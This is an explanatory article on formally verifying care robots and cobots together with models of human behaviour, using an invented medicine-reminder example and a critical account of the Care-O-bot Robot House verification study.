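# Formal verification of robots together with models of unpredictable people

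## What does it mean to verify a robot together with a person?

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets a stated requirement in every situation its model allows. Engineers have long applied it to computer hardware, communication protocols and aircraft controls. A smaller body of research applies it to robots that work close to people: care robots in the home, service robots in hospitals and offices, and cobots, which are industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Researchers build formal models of both the person and the robot and check them together. Most of their case studies date from 2012 to 2024. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on requirements for a robot that helps people to dress, lists earlier studies of service robots, astronaut-robot teams and a handover task in manufacturing.

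The model has to include the person because the answers to the most important questions depend on more than the robot's program. In an invented example, a robot reminds an elderly resident to take an evening tablet. It stops if the resident takes the tablet; otherwise it tries again, giving up after three reminders. Even if the program has no bugs, whether the resident gets the medicine depends on what the resident does, so somebody has to write down what the resident can do. Adding this human model "closes" the system, meaning that every input to the robot comes from inside the combined model, and a computer can work out everything that might follow.

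However, the result holds only for the resident in the model. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, call it unrealistic to verify a complete human–robot system, because physical systems are uncertain and people differ. They want the assumptions about the person stated openly, and they point to assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard technique in which the engineer proves that the robot behaves correctly provided that its input, here the person's behaviour, stays within a written assumption. If the person steps outside that assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. They also observe that one model can serve for every robot of a given type, while no model of a "typical" human exists.

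### States, runs and properties

A state gives the value of every quantity in the model at one moment. For the reminder robot, these are the number of reminders the robot has given and the number of tablets the resident has taken. After each reminder, the resident either takes the tablet or ignores the reminder. The model can then reach seven states, which make up its state space. A run is a path through the states from the start. This model has four runs, because the resident can take the tablet at the first, second or third reminder, or never.

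A property is a requirement in the form of a logical formula that a tool can check. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, supplies the vocabulary. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, single out two operators as among the most useful: G ("globally", or always) and F ("in future", or eventually). Two formulas for the reminder robot are:

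- G (tablets ≤ 1): at every moment of the run, the resident has taken at most one tablet.
- F (tablets ≥ 1): at some moment of the run, the resident has taken a tablet.

The G formula is a safety property, which rules out something bad, here a double dose. The F formula is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happen.

Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a model to see whether a property always holds. If it does not, the tool returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the property. All four runs of the reminder model satisfy G (tablets ≤ 1), so the robot appears safe, but this is partly because the human model gives the resident no way to take a tablet unprompted. If that option is added, the robot's program stays the same, and the robot does not notice such a dose, the tool returns a counterexample in which the resident takes a tablet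 without a reminder at half past seven, then heeds the first reminder and takes another.

Real residents have even more options. *When a notification at the right time is not enough*, a review of reminding robots in care, describes a field study in which older people often cancelled reminders and the robot failed to deliver some of them on time. A model in which the resident can only heed or ignore a reminder includes neither event.

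Plain "eventually" also sets no deadline. *Verification of Pain Medication Adherence in Older Adults Using Interactive Voice Reminders* (Shade, Rector and Kupzyk, 2019) tracked five women using electronic caps on their medicine bottles and found that the women took their medicine 55 minutes after the reminder on average, with a standard deviation of 100 minutes. Five people are too few to estimate a rate, but a spread that wide is reason enough for a designer to want a time limit. For example, F[0,60] (tablets ≥ 1) requires the resident to take at least one tablet within 60 minutes.

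A time limit adds a clock to the state, and each added variable multiplies the number of possible states. Suppose the resident and the robot can each be in any of five rooms, and a clock counts the minutes of a twelve-hour day. The seven states become as many as 126,000. Ten on/off sensors increase that to 129 million. Tools can handle even larger models. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than ten billion states each, though they credit the regularity of such protocols for making it feasible. When the model includes people, the modeller mostly has to leave things out. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) reports that it was hard to fit a person and a farm robot, each moving at its own pace, to a model checker's single clock,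 and stresses the need to choose a level of detail that keeps the computation manageable.

### Three readings of "unpredictable"

"People are unpredictable" can mean several different things in a formal model, and for the same robot they give different answers.

On the most cautious reading, any action on the list may happen. Modellers call this a nondeterministic choice. The options carry no probabilities, and the tool examines every one, however unlikely. The researchers who checked Care-O-bot, a home care robot, gave the resident choices of this kind. On this reading F (tablets ≥ 1) fails, and the counterexample is three ignored reminders. The failure does not show a programming error, because any robot that can only remind will fail against a resident who may always ignore it. The designer can change the robot so that it calls a carer after the third ignored reminder. The property "eventually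 the resident takes a tablet or the robot calls a carer" then holds on every run.

Tumova and colleagues describe nondeterminism as an adversarial player in a game, and exhaustive checking does in effect treat the person as an opponent. A guarantee that holds against an opponent is strong, but a failure tells us little. The verdict on F (tablets ≥ 1) is the same for a resident who ignores one reminder in a thousand as for one who ignores them all.

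Probabilities distinguish the two. Suppose the resident heeds each reminder with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Probabilistic model checking calculates the exact probability that the property holds, which it can do here by working backwards from the last reminder. Just before the third reminder, the chance of success is 0.7. Before the second it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. Before the first it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.973, which equals 1 − 0.3³. The resident therefore takes the medicine on 97.3% of evenings, which meets a requirement of "at least 95%". According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the earliest such algorithms date from the 1980s and checked randomised computer programs. Analysts have since applied the method to human behaviour as well, for example to patients with insulin pumps and to a pharmacy's procedures.

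For models too large to search, there is a cheaper route. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, survey the alternative of simulating a finite number of runs and drawing a statistical conclusion from them. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give a simple bound on how many runs are enough:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

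Here ε is the margin of error and δ the accepted risk that the true value lies outside it. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 simulated evenings, regardless of the size of the state space. A margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. Budde and colleagues also found that many existing tools rely on statistical shortcuts and return wrong intervals more often than their stated confidence allows. Even a sound tool controls only the sampling error, not any error in the assumed model of the resident, which is the same in every simulated evening. And a simulator needs probabilities to draw each step, so the method works best on models without free choices.

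Many models of people need free choices and probabilities together. A Markov decision process provides for both. It consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over the next state. Suppose that the resident may be in the kitchen or the bedroom when a reminder comes, with no known pattern, and heeds it with probability 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.5 in the bedroom. The room is a free choice, the response a matter of chance. The tool then calculates the lowest and the highest probability of success over all ways of making the free choices. To find the lowest it applies the same backward calculation as before, but takes the worse room at each step:

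V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where V(s) is the chance of success from state s and P(s, a, s′) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A resident who is always in the bedroom takes the medicine on 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of evenings, one who is always in the kitchen on 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%.

The third reading, on which a probability exists but the designer knows it only within bounds, say between 0.5 and 0.9, gives the same two figures. At 0.5 the resident misses one evening in eight, and at 0.9 one in a thousand. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain the theory in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* as a game against an imaginary player, "nature", who selects the least favourable probabilities in the permitted range. The modeller has to decide whether nature selects once, as for a resident with a fixed but unknown habit, or again at every step, as for one whose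 mood changes. The decision makes no difference in this example, because 0.5 at every step is the worst case either way.

### When lapses come together

The 97.3% also assumes that ignoring one reminder has no bearing on whether the resident ignores the next. Suppose the resident sleeps through all three reminders on 10% of evenings, while the heeding rate, averaged over all evenings, stays at 0.7. On the other evenings the rate must then be 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. The chance of a missed dose is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³, or about 11%, which is four times what it was. Success falls to about 89.0%. If the reminders were independent, the heeding rate would have to fall from 0.7 to about 0.52 to lower success as much. A designer who measured only responses to the first reminder would not detect the dependence, because the resident heeds that reminder on 70% of evenings whether or not the reminders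 are independent.

Bounds on the average chance that the resident heeds a reminder do not guarantee a valid worst case. If the resident sleeps through 20% of evenings and the average is still 0.7, the chance of success drops to 79.8%, well below the calculated worst case of 87.5%. When the first two reminders have failed, the resident is probably asleep, and the chance that they heed the third is only about 5%. A valid range would have to cover the chance of heeding each reminder given what happened at the earlier ones.

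Records of real medicine-taking suggest that lapses come in runs. Mallayasamy, Chaturvedula and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Demographic and Socio-Behavioral Factors on Adherence to HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis*, analysed electronic records from the pill containers of 920 people in Kenya and Uganda who were to take one dose a day. By their counts, a missed day followed a day with a dose about 11% of the time, and followed another missed day about 72% of the time. A model that treated each day as an independent coin toss, with a different bias for each person, predicted about 45,000 cases of two missed days in a row. The records contained 62,747, so the clustering is not only due to some people being more forgetful than others. A model in which each day depends on the day before came within about 1,000 of the recorded count. The study covered daily doses rather than reminders minutes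 apart, and its participants were younger than the residents of most care homes, so these percentages should not be used directly in a robot's human model, but the pattern is still a reason to avoid modelling lapses as independent coin tosses.

Human behavior also varies from person to person. Knights, Heidary and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating digital medicine ingestion data from seriously mentally ill patients*, followed 77 patients whose pills contained a sensor. After a missed dose, 22% of the patients always took the next one. Among the rest, the median chance of taking it was one half.

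Nuclear engineers met this problem decades ago, when they had to estimate how often control-room staff would make several mistakes in a row. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a handbook from 1983, offers five levels of dependence. Each one mixes the basic chance of failure with certain failure, in fixed proportions. Applied to the reminder robot, with a basic chance of 30% that the resident ignores a reminder, the levels give the following:

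| Dependence | Weight on certain failure | Chance of ignoring a reminder after ignoring the last | Medicine taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 30% | 97.3% |
| Low | 5% | 33.5% | 96.6% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 40% | 95.2% |
| High | 50% | 65% | 87.3% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |

The choice of row matters a great deal, but the weights are poorly supported. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook documented no basis for the weights and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park's first estimates, from students on a reactor simulator, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, out of at most 16, so the spread may be largely noise.

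A single weight also doesn't show why the errors are dependent. *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* (Boring, 2015) distinguishes direct dependence, where one error leads to the next, from indirect dependence, where a shared influence such as stress raises the chance of both. The sleeping resident is an example of indirect dependence. The modeller can represent it faithfully by adding a variable, asleep or awake, that is set at random at the start of the evening. This at most doubles the state space. Stress is harder to add because, according to Boring, it builds up gradually and lingers after its cause has gone, so the model needs states for how far it has risen or faded.

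## How can a person be written down as a formal model?

The resident in the reminder example has two options after each reminder and, in some versions, a probability for each. Published human models contain much more, and they describe different aspects of a person. A cognitive model describes the knowledge and reasoning behind behaviour. A task model sets out the steps of a job and their permitted order. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each thing the person might do. Askarpour groups the literature this way in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) and notes that the approaches overlap, since a cognitive or task model can also include probabilities.

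### Cockpits, cash machines and shared rooms

Researchers built most of these models for people who operate a machine through a panel or a screen. In aviation, a major worry was mode confusion, in which the pilot's idea of what the automation is doing differs from what it is doing. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe studies that represented the pilot only as the inputs a pilot could give. One of them searched for every unexpected input that could trigger a particular flight guidance mode. Other researchers wrote down the pilot's beliefs about the machine as a separate model and compared it with the real system. One proposal for finding out what pilots believe was to start from questionnaires and refine the result step by step, but Wang and Pinto still call it a challenge to extract an accurate mental model from an operator.

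Paul Curzon, Rimvydas Rukšėnas and Ann Blandford worked on interactive devices more generally. They were interested in the post-completion error, in which a person achieves the main goal and then skips the steps that should follow, as when a bank customer takes the cash and leaves the card in the machine. In 2004 Curzon and Blandford used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a machine built to certain design rules gives their model user no opportunity for such errors. Askarpour objects that this ignores the cases in which people do make a mistake. The objection seems too harsh for a cash machine, because holding back the cash until the customer removes the card prevents the error. But no comparable rule stops a worker from putting a hand in the path of a robot arm.

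When someone uses a computer, only their key presses affect the machine, and it poses no physical danger to them. When they share a room with a robot, the model also needs to include where they are and how fast they are moving. A person can come to harm while standing still, or do two things at once, such as waving to the robot while walking towards it. Askarpour leaves interface models out of the review because physical safety was never a concern in that work.

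### Models of the mind

ACT-R and SOAR are cognitive architectures, general programs for simulating human thought to which a modeller adds the knowledge for a particular job. ACT-R stores facts separately from rules, which represent know-how, and a pattern matcher picks the rule that fits the current situation. For the evening tablet, a fact might be "the tablets are in the blue box" and a rule "if the goal is to take the tablet and the box is at hand, open it". A simulated resident who cannot recall the fact may stand in the kitchen and open nothing, even though nobody programmed that mistake. These architectures can also represent slower changes. *Extending Causal Models from Machines into Humans* (2019), for example, mentions a simulated pilot who learns to be careless.

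Model checkers cannot take ACT-R or SOAR models directly as input. Researchers must first translate the models and simplify them heavily to keep the state space manageable. Wang and Pinto report that researchers turned a SOAR model of air traffic contingency procedures into an automaton, a machine made of states and transitions, and verified safety properties as they gave the automation more autonomy. According to Askarpour, SOAR has another drawback for modelling a person working beside a robot, because it permits only one operation at a time.

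Programmable user models are closer to what a model checker needs. As Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications*, explain, they consist of goals, actions and rules for the person's knowledge of how to act, and they separate the decision to do something from the physical act. A small version for the resident could read:

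- The goal is to have swallowed the tablet.
- If the goal is not met and the box is within reach, the resident may decide to take a tablet from it.
- After that decision, the resident reaches for the box and swallows a tablet.
- If the goal is met, the resident may stop.

Each "may" is a nondeterministic choice. A model checker will find a run in which the resident swallows the tablet and walks off with the box still open. This is a post-completion error, and it follows from the rules although none of them mentions it. Separating the decision from the act also matters near a robot, because the robot might move the box after the resident has decided to reach for it. Curzon, Rukšėnas and Blandford later distinguished naive from experienced users in models of this kind.

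A few researchers have modelled belief directly, in logics with operators for "knows" and "believes". Wang and Pinto describe an application to Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. The analysis reproduced the investigators' conclusion that, just before the crash, the pilots believed none of the signals on the cockpit display. However, the standard logic of knowledge assumes that people know everything that follows from the facts they know, so it cannot represent a resident who fails to draw an obvious conclusion.

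### Models of the task

Human factors engineers have long described jobs as hierarchies that break a large activity into smaller ones and finally into single actions. The Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), which Matthew Bolton, Radu Siminiceanu and Ellen Bass presented in 2011, makes such a hierarchy precise enough to check. Bolton (2017) explains the notation in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*. An activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. An operator specifies how the activity's parts are carried out: "ord" means all of them in the listed order, "and_seq" all of them one at a time in any order, and "xor" exactly one of them.

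Suppose a resident's activity "take the evening tablet" has the precondition that the reminder has sounded, and four actions: fetch the pill box, fill a glass, swallow the tablet, put the box back. Each action is ready, executing or done. Under the operator "ord", the resident can start filling the glass only when fetching the box is done. If the modeller instead groups the first two actions under "and_seq", the resident may do either one first. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) describes software that translates such models for a model checker. Analysts have applied the notation to cars, aircraft and medical systems.

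A task model specifies what a person should do, so by itself it produces a resident who always follows it. It also determines what counts as an error. Filling the glass first is an error under "ord" but normal behaviour under "and_seq", though the action is the same and harmless in both cases. Specialists disagree about the word "error". *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* warns that the term's simplicity can have unintended consequences for safety and justice. In a formal model, the word means only a departure from the plan the modeller wrote.

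### Where the probabilities come from

Some probabilities come from recordings. Askarpour cites a model that learned people's movements from GPS and mobile phone data, and doubts that such data are detailed enough to model work beside a robot, because they can show a person crossing a small workspace but not handing a part to the gripper.

The alternative is to take probabilities from human reliability analysis, the field that produced THERP and its dependence levels. Bolton and colleagues criticise THERP and similar early methods for treating human errors much like equipment failures. They prefer the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), published by Erik Hollnagel in 1998, which gives more weight to the circumstances in which people work. The analyst rates nine working conditions, including time pressure, time of day and experience, as improving performance, reducing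 it or making no difference. The ratings place the person in one of four modes of control, from "strategic" down to "scrambled", and each mode has a range of error probabilities.

To estimate a single probability that a step fails, the analyst decides whether the step is mainly observation, interpretation, planning or execution, picks the most likely way for it to fail, looks up a basic probability for that failure and scales it for the conditions. Swallowing the tablet is execution, and the most likely failure may be that the resident doesn't do it. If the basic probability were 1% and the factor for a resident in a hurry were 5 (both numbers are invented), the resident in the model would miss the tablet on 5% of evenings.

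Bolton and colleagues regard CREAM as well validated because analysts have used it in nuclear plants, factories and hospitals. But wide use is weak evidence that its numbers are right, and their paper cites a study by Bedford and others that found large error ranges and inconsistent predictions among three versions of the method. The numbers also come from trained staff at work, so they may not apply to people using a robot at home.

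### Eight ways to get a tablet wrong

Hollnagel also supplied the most popular vocabulary for mistakes. An error phenotype is the visible form of a mistake, whatever its mental cause. Askarpour takes eight simple phenotypes from Hollnagel's 1998 book. The table applies them to an invented example in which the resident should fetch the box, fill a glass, swallow one evening tablet between eight and nine o'clock, and put the box back.

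| Phenotype | What the resident does | One evening tablet, on time? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Swallows a second evening tablet | No |
| Reversal | Fills the glass before fetching the box | Yes |
| Omission | Puts the box back without taking a tablet | No |
| Delay | Swallows the tablet at eleven | No |
| Premature action | Swallows the tablet at six | No |
| Replacement | Swallows a morning tablet instead | No |
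| Insertion | Fills the glass again after putting the box back | Yes |
| Intrusion | Answers the telephone before fetching the box | Yes |

An insertion is an action from elsewhere in the task, while an intrusion is an action unrelated to the task. The boundaries between error types are not firm. Bolton, following a 1993 work by Hollnagel, lists nine simple phenotypes, separates late starts from late finishes and treats reversal as a compound. In *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (2019), Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues merged several of the eight phenotypes, since reversing two actions means doing one early and the other late. They then had to add two kinds of error for work beside robots, acting in the wrong place and performing an action poorly.

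Longer mistakes combine the simple ones. The cobot researchers credit a set of these compound forms to Robert Fields, whose 2001 thesis at the University of York dealt with erroneous actions in critical systems. Hollnagel had already described compound errors in 1993. In undershooting, an action stops too early, as when the resident half fills the glass. In overshooting, it continues too long because the person does not notice that it is complete, and the glass overflows. A resident who breaks off to feed the cat and then returns to the tablet is side-tracked. In capture, an unrelated sequence replaces the right one, as when the resident goes into the kitchen, makes the usual cup of tea and never gets to the tablet. In branching, the person chooses a wrong sequence, such as the morning medicine routine in the evening. Fields's diagram also includes restarting and jumping.

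None of these terms explains why the error happened. The mental cause is called the genotype, and the standard reference for it is James Reason's 1990 classification. Reason separates slips, where a person knows what to do but attention fails, from mistakes, where the person applies a wrong rule or lacks the knowledge to make a good plan. The resident who puts the box back without taking a tablet may have lost track after a telephone call, or may wrongly believe that tonight's dose is already taken. The phenotype is omission in both cases, which is enough for a model checker to work out what the robot will do next. The cause matters when the designer looks for a remedy, because another reminder may help a distracted resident, but a resident who believes the dose is already taken will probably ignore that reminder too.

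Bolton and colleagues have tried to connect the two levels. Their 2012 method replaced every action in a task model with a small structure that could perform the action, omit it, repeat it or do something else. Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, instead derived errors from misapplied knowledge, where the person fails to attend to a condition in the task model and so acts, repeats or stops at the wrong point. Bolton's 2017 taxonomy extends this idea. If the resident takes the tablet before the reminder has sounded, the visible error is an action at the wrong time, and the violated precondition identifies what the resident failed to notice. The taxonomy works for slips but is less informative about someone who starts with the wrong plan, because it assumes a trained person who knows the task.

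### Which models suit a shared workspace?

Askarpour's review compares this literature in a table of 32 rows, some of which cover several papers. The columns record each model's type, whether it includes errors, whether it has a formal definition and whether it suits collaboration between people and robots. Askarpour judges the models in three rows suitable for such collaboration and those in eighteen unsuitable, and leaves eleven rows open.

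Each family of models has different limitations. ACT-R and SOAR take a lot of work to formalise, and the existing translations depend on their case studies or on arbitrary simplifications. Programmable user models are easier to adapt, but the simplified versions are not general enough to reuse in a new scenario. Task models are so specific to their task that a slight change in it can require significant changes to the model, and many leave out error. Probabilistic models lack data.

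The three approved rows are a 2013 probabilistic model in which the person does everything correctly, a 2019 method by Bolton and two co-authors for generating errors from task models, and the 2019 cobot model of Askarpour and colleagues. Only the cobot model has ticks for all three of errors, formal definition and shared workspaces. The table is more useful for finding papers than for ranking models, because it favours Askarpour's own work and several entries look wrong. Askarpour marks the EOFM as not formalised, although it has a published formal semantics and a translator for a model checker. With that corrected, Bolton's 2019 method would tie with the cobot model. Askarpour also appears to confuse SAL, an extension of ACT-R, with the Symbolic Analysis Laboratory, the set of model checkers that Bolton's group uses.

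Askarpour concludes that the inner workings of the mind add little to a safety analysis and that the modeller can treat the mind as a black box. That is reasonable for a single collision, but over a series of events the cause of a person's behaviour can change the odds, as with the resident who sleeps through all three reminders. One extra variable may capture that cause without a full cognitive architecture.

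The review also says that inserting phenotypes into a model by hand "produces too many false negatives", meaning hazards that the analysis misses. Its conclusion instead warns of false positives, meaning reports of a hazard where the situation is safe. Askarpour must mean false positives, because the proposed remedy is to give the phenotypes probabilities. Probabilities can rank an unlikely alarm lower, but they cannot reveal a mistake that nobody put into the model.

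The pill task shows how the alarms multiply. Suppose, for simplicity, that at each of the four steps the resident either acts correctly or makes one of the eight errors. There are then 9⁴ = 6,561 possible evenings, and in only 33 of them does the resident make at most one error. In all the others, the resident gets at least half the task wrong. Any of these runs that breaks the property is a genuine counterexample, since the model allows it. It is a false alarm only in the sense that hardly anyone behaves like that, which cannot be determined from the model. Inserting errors automatically does not reduce these false alarms either, because it puts the same errors everywhere. An analyst who inserts them by hand may also forget one, so the phrase "false negatives" has some justification. Askarpour gives no count of spurious results, and the size of the problem remains unknown.

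Both Bolton's group and the cobot researchers limit the number of errors per run. A limit of one leaves 33 evenings to check in the pill example, but the proof then covers only residents who make at most one mistake. That limitation matters if lapses come in clusters, as the medicine records suggest.

Askarpour's final recommendation is a task model that includes errors and probabilities. In 2017 Askarpour and colleagues had declined to use probabilities, partly because they had no realistic values and partly because they wanted a safeguard for every error that engineers considered relevant, however rare. Better data does not explain the change, since the 2020 review still describes the lack of data as the biggest issue. Probabilities are attractive because they could let a company skip an expensive safeguard against an error that almost never happens. Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues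 (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, have since given phenotypes adjustable likelihoods.

### Reviews and models since 2020

Wang and Pinto cover much of the same ground for aviation. They agree that cognitive models are harder to verify than task models, but they value them more because cognitive models can produce errors without a researcher having to add them. In their comparison, they found little support for uncertainty and few tools that connect a modelling notation to a verifier. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews machine learning for human error in safety-critical industries. It is more relevant to where the data might come from than to how to write a model for a proof.

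Recent work on robots often uses a much simpler model of a person. Tumova and colleagues find that some methods rely on feedback from the person instead of modeling them explicitly. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sketches an assembly cell in which the worker is modeled as a script of gestures with random timing. If real runs differ from the simulation, the engineers revise the script, the interaction protocol or the time limits.

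Another obstacle, according to Hendry (2025) in *Human-Robot Interaction in the Design and Verification of Robotic Systems*, is that the people who know most about human behaviour, psychologists and human factors engineers, can rarely use the tools. Hendry offers them a notation called RoboScene. It resembles the sequence diagrams that software engineers draw to show who does what and when, but can also represent people with different traits. Each diagram has an exact meaning in tock-CSP, a mathematical language for describing processes and their timing, so a proof can include a psychologist's assumption about, say, hesitant users.

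## What was proved about a care robot in a house with a resident?

Computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, working with a team at the University of Hertfordshire, modelled the Care-O-bot robot, a house and one resident, and used a model checker to test four requirements. The checker found no errors. Care-O-bot is a mobile "robot butler" from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, with an arm, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. The University of Hertfordshire kept one in its Robot House, a suburban three-bedroom house near Hatfield with more than 50 sensors in its furniture, plumbing and appliances. The work predates RoboScene, and its human model contains no psychology, only a list of things that the resident might do in the next hour. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2015, in print 2016)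 gives the fullest account.

### From the robot's rules to the model checker

Care-O-bot chooses its actions using 31 IF-THEN rules in a database. Under one rule, if the tray is up and empty, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray, turns the light white and records that the tray is down. Other rules cover answering the doorbell, reporting an open fridge and reminding the resident about medicine. The study left out the separate software that plans routes, avoids obstacles and moves the arm, so in the model a robot that sets off for the kitchen always arrives.

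The researchers rewrote the rules in Brahms, a language that NASA has used to simulate teams of astronauts and robots. A Brahms model consists of agents. Each agent has beliefs, which are stored values such as "the tray is up", and workframes, which are instructions of the form "when this is true, do that". Care-O-bot's rules are so much like workframes that most became one workframe each. The model has agents for the robot, the resident, the house with its sensor readings, and a clock.

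The Brahms software can only simulate one run at a time. A program called BrahmsToPromela translates the model into PROMELA, the input language of the model checker SPIN, so that every run can be searched. Engineers have used SPIN on flood barriers and space missions. Stocker, Dennis and colleagues (2012), in *Verifying Brahms Human-Robot Teamwork Models*, introduced this translator with an invented home-care scenario involving a person, a human carer, a robot and a house. Stocker (2013), in *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, concedes that no model is guaranteed to represent a human in a given situation, and therefore aims to check the procedures on the assumption that people act rationally. This assumption fits awkwardly with the thesis's home-care example, in which the robot helps a person with dementia.

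Nobody has proved the translator correct. Brahms is proprietary, so the Liverpool group could not read its source code. They worked out a formal definition of the language with its designer, Maarten Sierhuis, and discussed it with NASA engineers. Dixon's 2015 talk, *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants-Part 2*, describes the other checks. The group inspected the translator's code, compared simulations in SPIN and Brahms, and tried properties whose answers they already knew. These are sensible tests, but they could all miss a mistake, which would affect every result below that used Brahms.

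### Six options an hour

The scenario runs from noon to nine in the evening. Each hour, the resident can sit down and watch television, go to the living room, go to the kitchen, send the robot to either of those rooms, or do nothing. At five o'clock the resident needs medicine. The resident in the model always accepts when the robot offers to watch television together, although a real person could send it back to its charger or tell it to carry on with what it was doing.

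In Brahms, the resident agent chooses what to do each hour by going down the list in order of priority. Each option has a "belief-certainty", the percentage chance that the resident takes it up when the agent reaches it. If the resident takes up none of them, it does nothing that hour. For example, if all five active options had a certainty of 20%, the resident would take up the first in 20% of hours and the fifth in about 8%, and would do nothing in about 33%.

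These percentages almost certainly never reach the model checker, SPIN, which cannot attach probabilities to steps. In *A Formal Semantics for Brahms*, Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues explain that the figure is a probability but leave it out for simplicity. Webster and colleagues describe the resident's choice as nondeterministic, and as random only when Brahms simulates the model. A certainty of 20% therefore means "this may or may not happen", and 1% or 99% would give the same verification result.

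The researchers checked four properties:

- If the resident tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the resident tells the robot to go to the living-room sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If somebody has occupied the sofa for at least an hour, the television is on and the robot has not yet offered to watch with them, it eventually comes to the sofa and offers.
- If it is five o'clock, the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due.

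The last of these, with B for "believes", is

G ( B_clock (time = 5 pm) → F B_robot (medicine due) )

The other three properties also refer to beliefs. For example, the kitchen property starts from the robot's belief about what the resident believes and ends with the robot's belief that it is in the kitchen.

### Four and a half days of one person's life

The conference paper *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014) first reported these properties. It described its model of the person as "basic" and called for a more realistic one. For the journal article, the researchers used sensor data. In May 2013 one person lived in the Robot House for four days and eleven hours, while software turned the sensor readings into a log of activities. The log has 569 entries, each recording the start or end of an activity, such as preparing a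 hot drink.

Building a human model from an activity log replaces the modeller's guesses about what people do at home with recorded data, but errors in the log carry over into the model. The software logged a person as asleep if the bed sensor was active and the bedroom lamp had been off for five seconds, so somebody lying awake in the dark would be recorded as asleep.

The researchers built three further residents from the log. The first replays it. Each entry became a workframe that makes the resident do what the real person did, at the same second. They could not check the full log because its translation needed more than the 255 symbolic names that SPIN allows in one type. The longest piece they could check was the first 21 hours, from about 11 p.m. on a Sunday to 8 p.m. on Monday.

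A replay has only one run, so exhaustive search adds little. The replay is also a weak test of the kitchen and sofa properties. The log seems to contain no commands to the robot, since the researchers had to carry those over from the six-option model when they built the next resident. If nobody gives a command, "if the resident tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there" is true whatever the robot does. Webster and colleagues suggest that an engineer could find faults in the model by comparing the replay with what the real robot did over the same 21 hours, but they don't report making this comparison.

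The second of these residents can choose among 26 activities, regardless of the order or frequency in which the real person did them. The log shows 22 of these activities, and the rest are four of the earlier options that were missing from it.

This modelled resident can do only one thing at a time, but in the log the real person enters the bathroom and, fifteen seconds later, uses the toilet while still there. For the final model, a program collected every set of activities that overlapped in the log and made each of the 133 sets a single option. In one of them, the resident is sitting in the dining area, having a meal and taking medicine at the same time.

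| Model of the resident | Options | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly choice | 6 | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 seconds |
| Replay of 21 hours | 1 | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 seconds |
| Single activities | 26 | 1.12 to 1.30 million | 104 to 111 seconds |
| Overlapping activities | 133 | 4.25 to 4.59 million | 848 to 872 seconds |

The figures are ranges because each property needs a slightly different search. All four properties held in all four models. The researchers ran the checks on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The last model used up to about six, which left little room for a resident several times more complicated.

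### What the proofs cover

Webster and colleagues conclude that each model gives "a degree of assurance" that the robot is safe for one person in the Robot House, and that the four together give more. They caution that the four properties are a small subset of the robot's requirements, enough for a proof of concept, and that no model can fully represent the real situation. In their 2014 paper, they add that the models of the robot and its surroundings need validation before anyone can trust the results. The wider project assigned some of that validation to experiments with people, including one in the same house about trust in a faulty robot, and to a parallel study of a handover task in Bristol.

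Each of the four properties requires only that the robot eventually respond if something happens. None rules out harm, so "safe" is too strong a word. A robot could run over the resident's foot on the way to the kitchen and still satisfy the kitchen property.

The medicine property is weaker than its description. The article says at one point that the robot "will always remind the person" at five, but the formula only requires that a value eventually be set in the robot's memory. It doesn't require the robot to say anything, or the resident to hear the reminder or take the medicine. Since "eventually" has no time limit, a robot that registered the medicine at a quarter to nine would also satisfy the formula.

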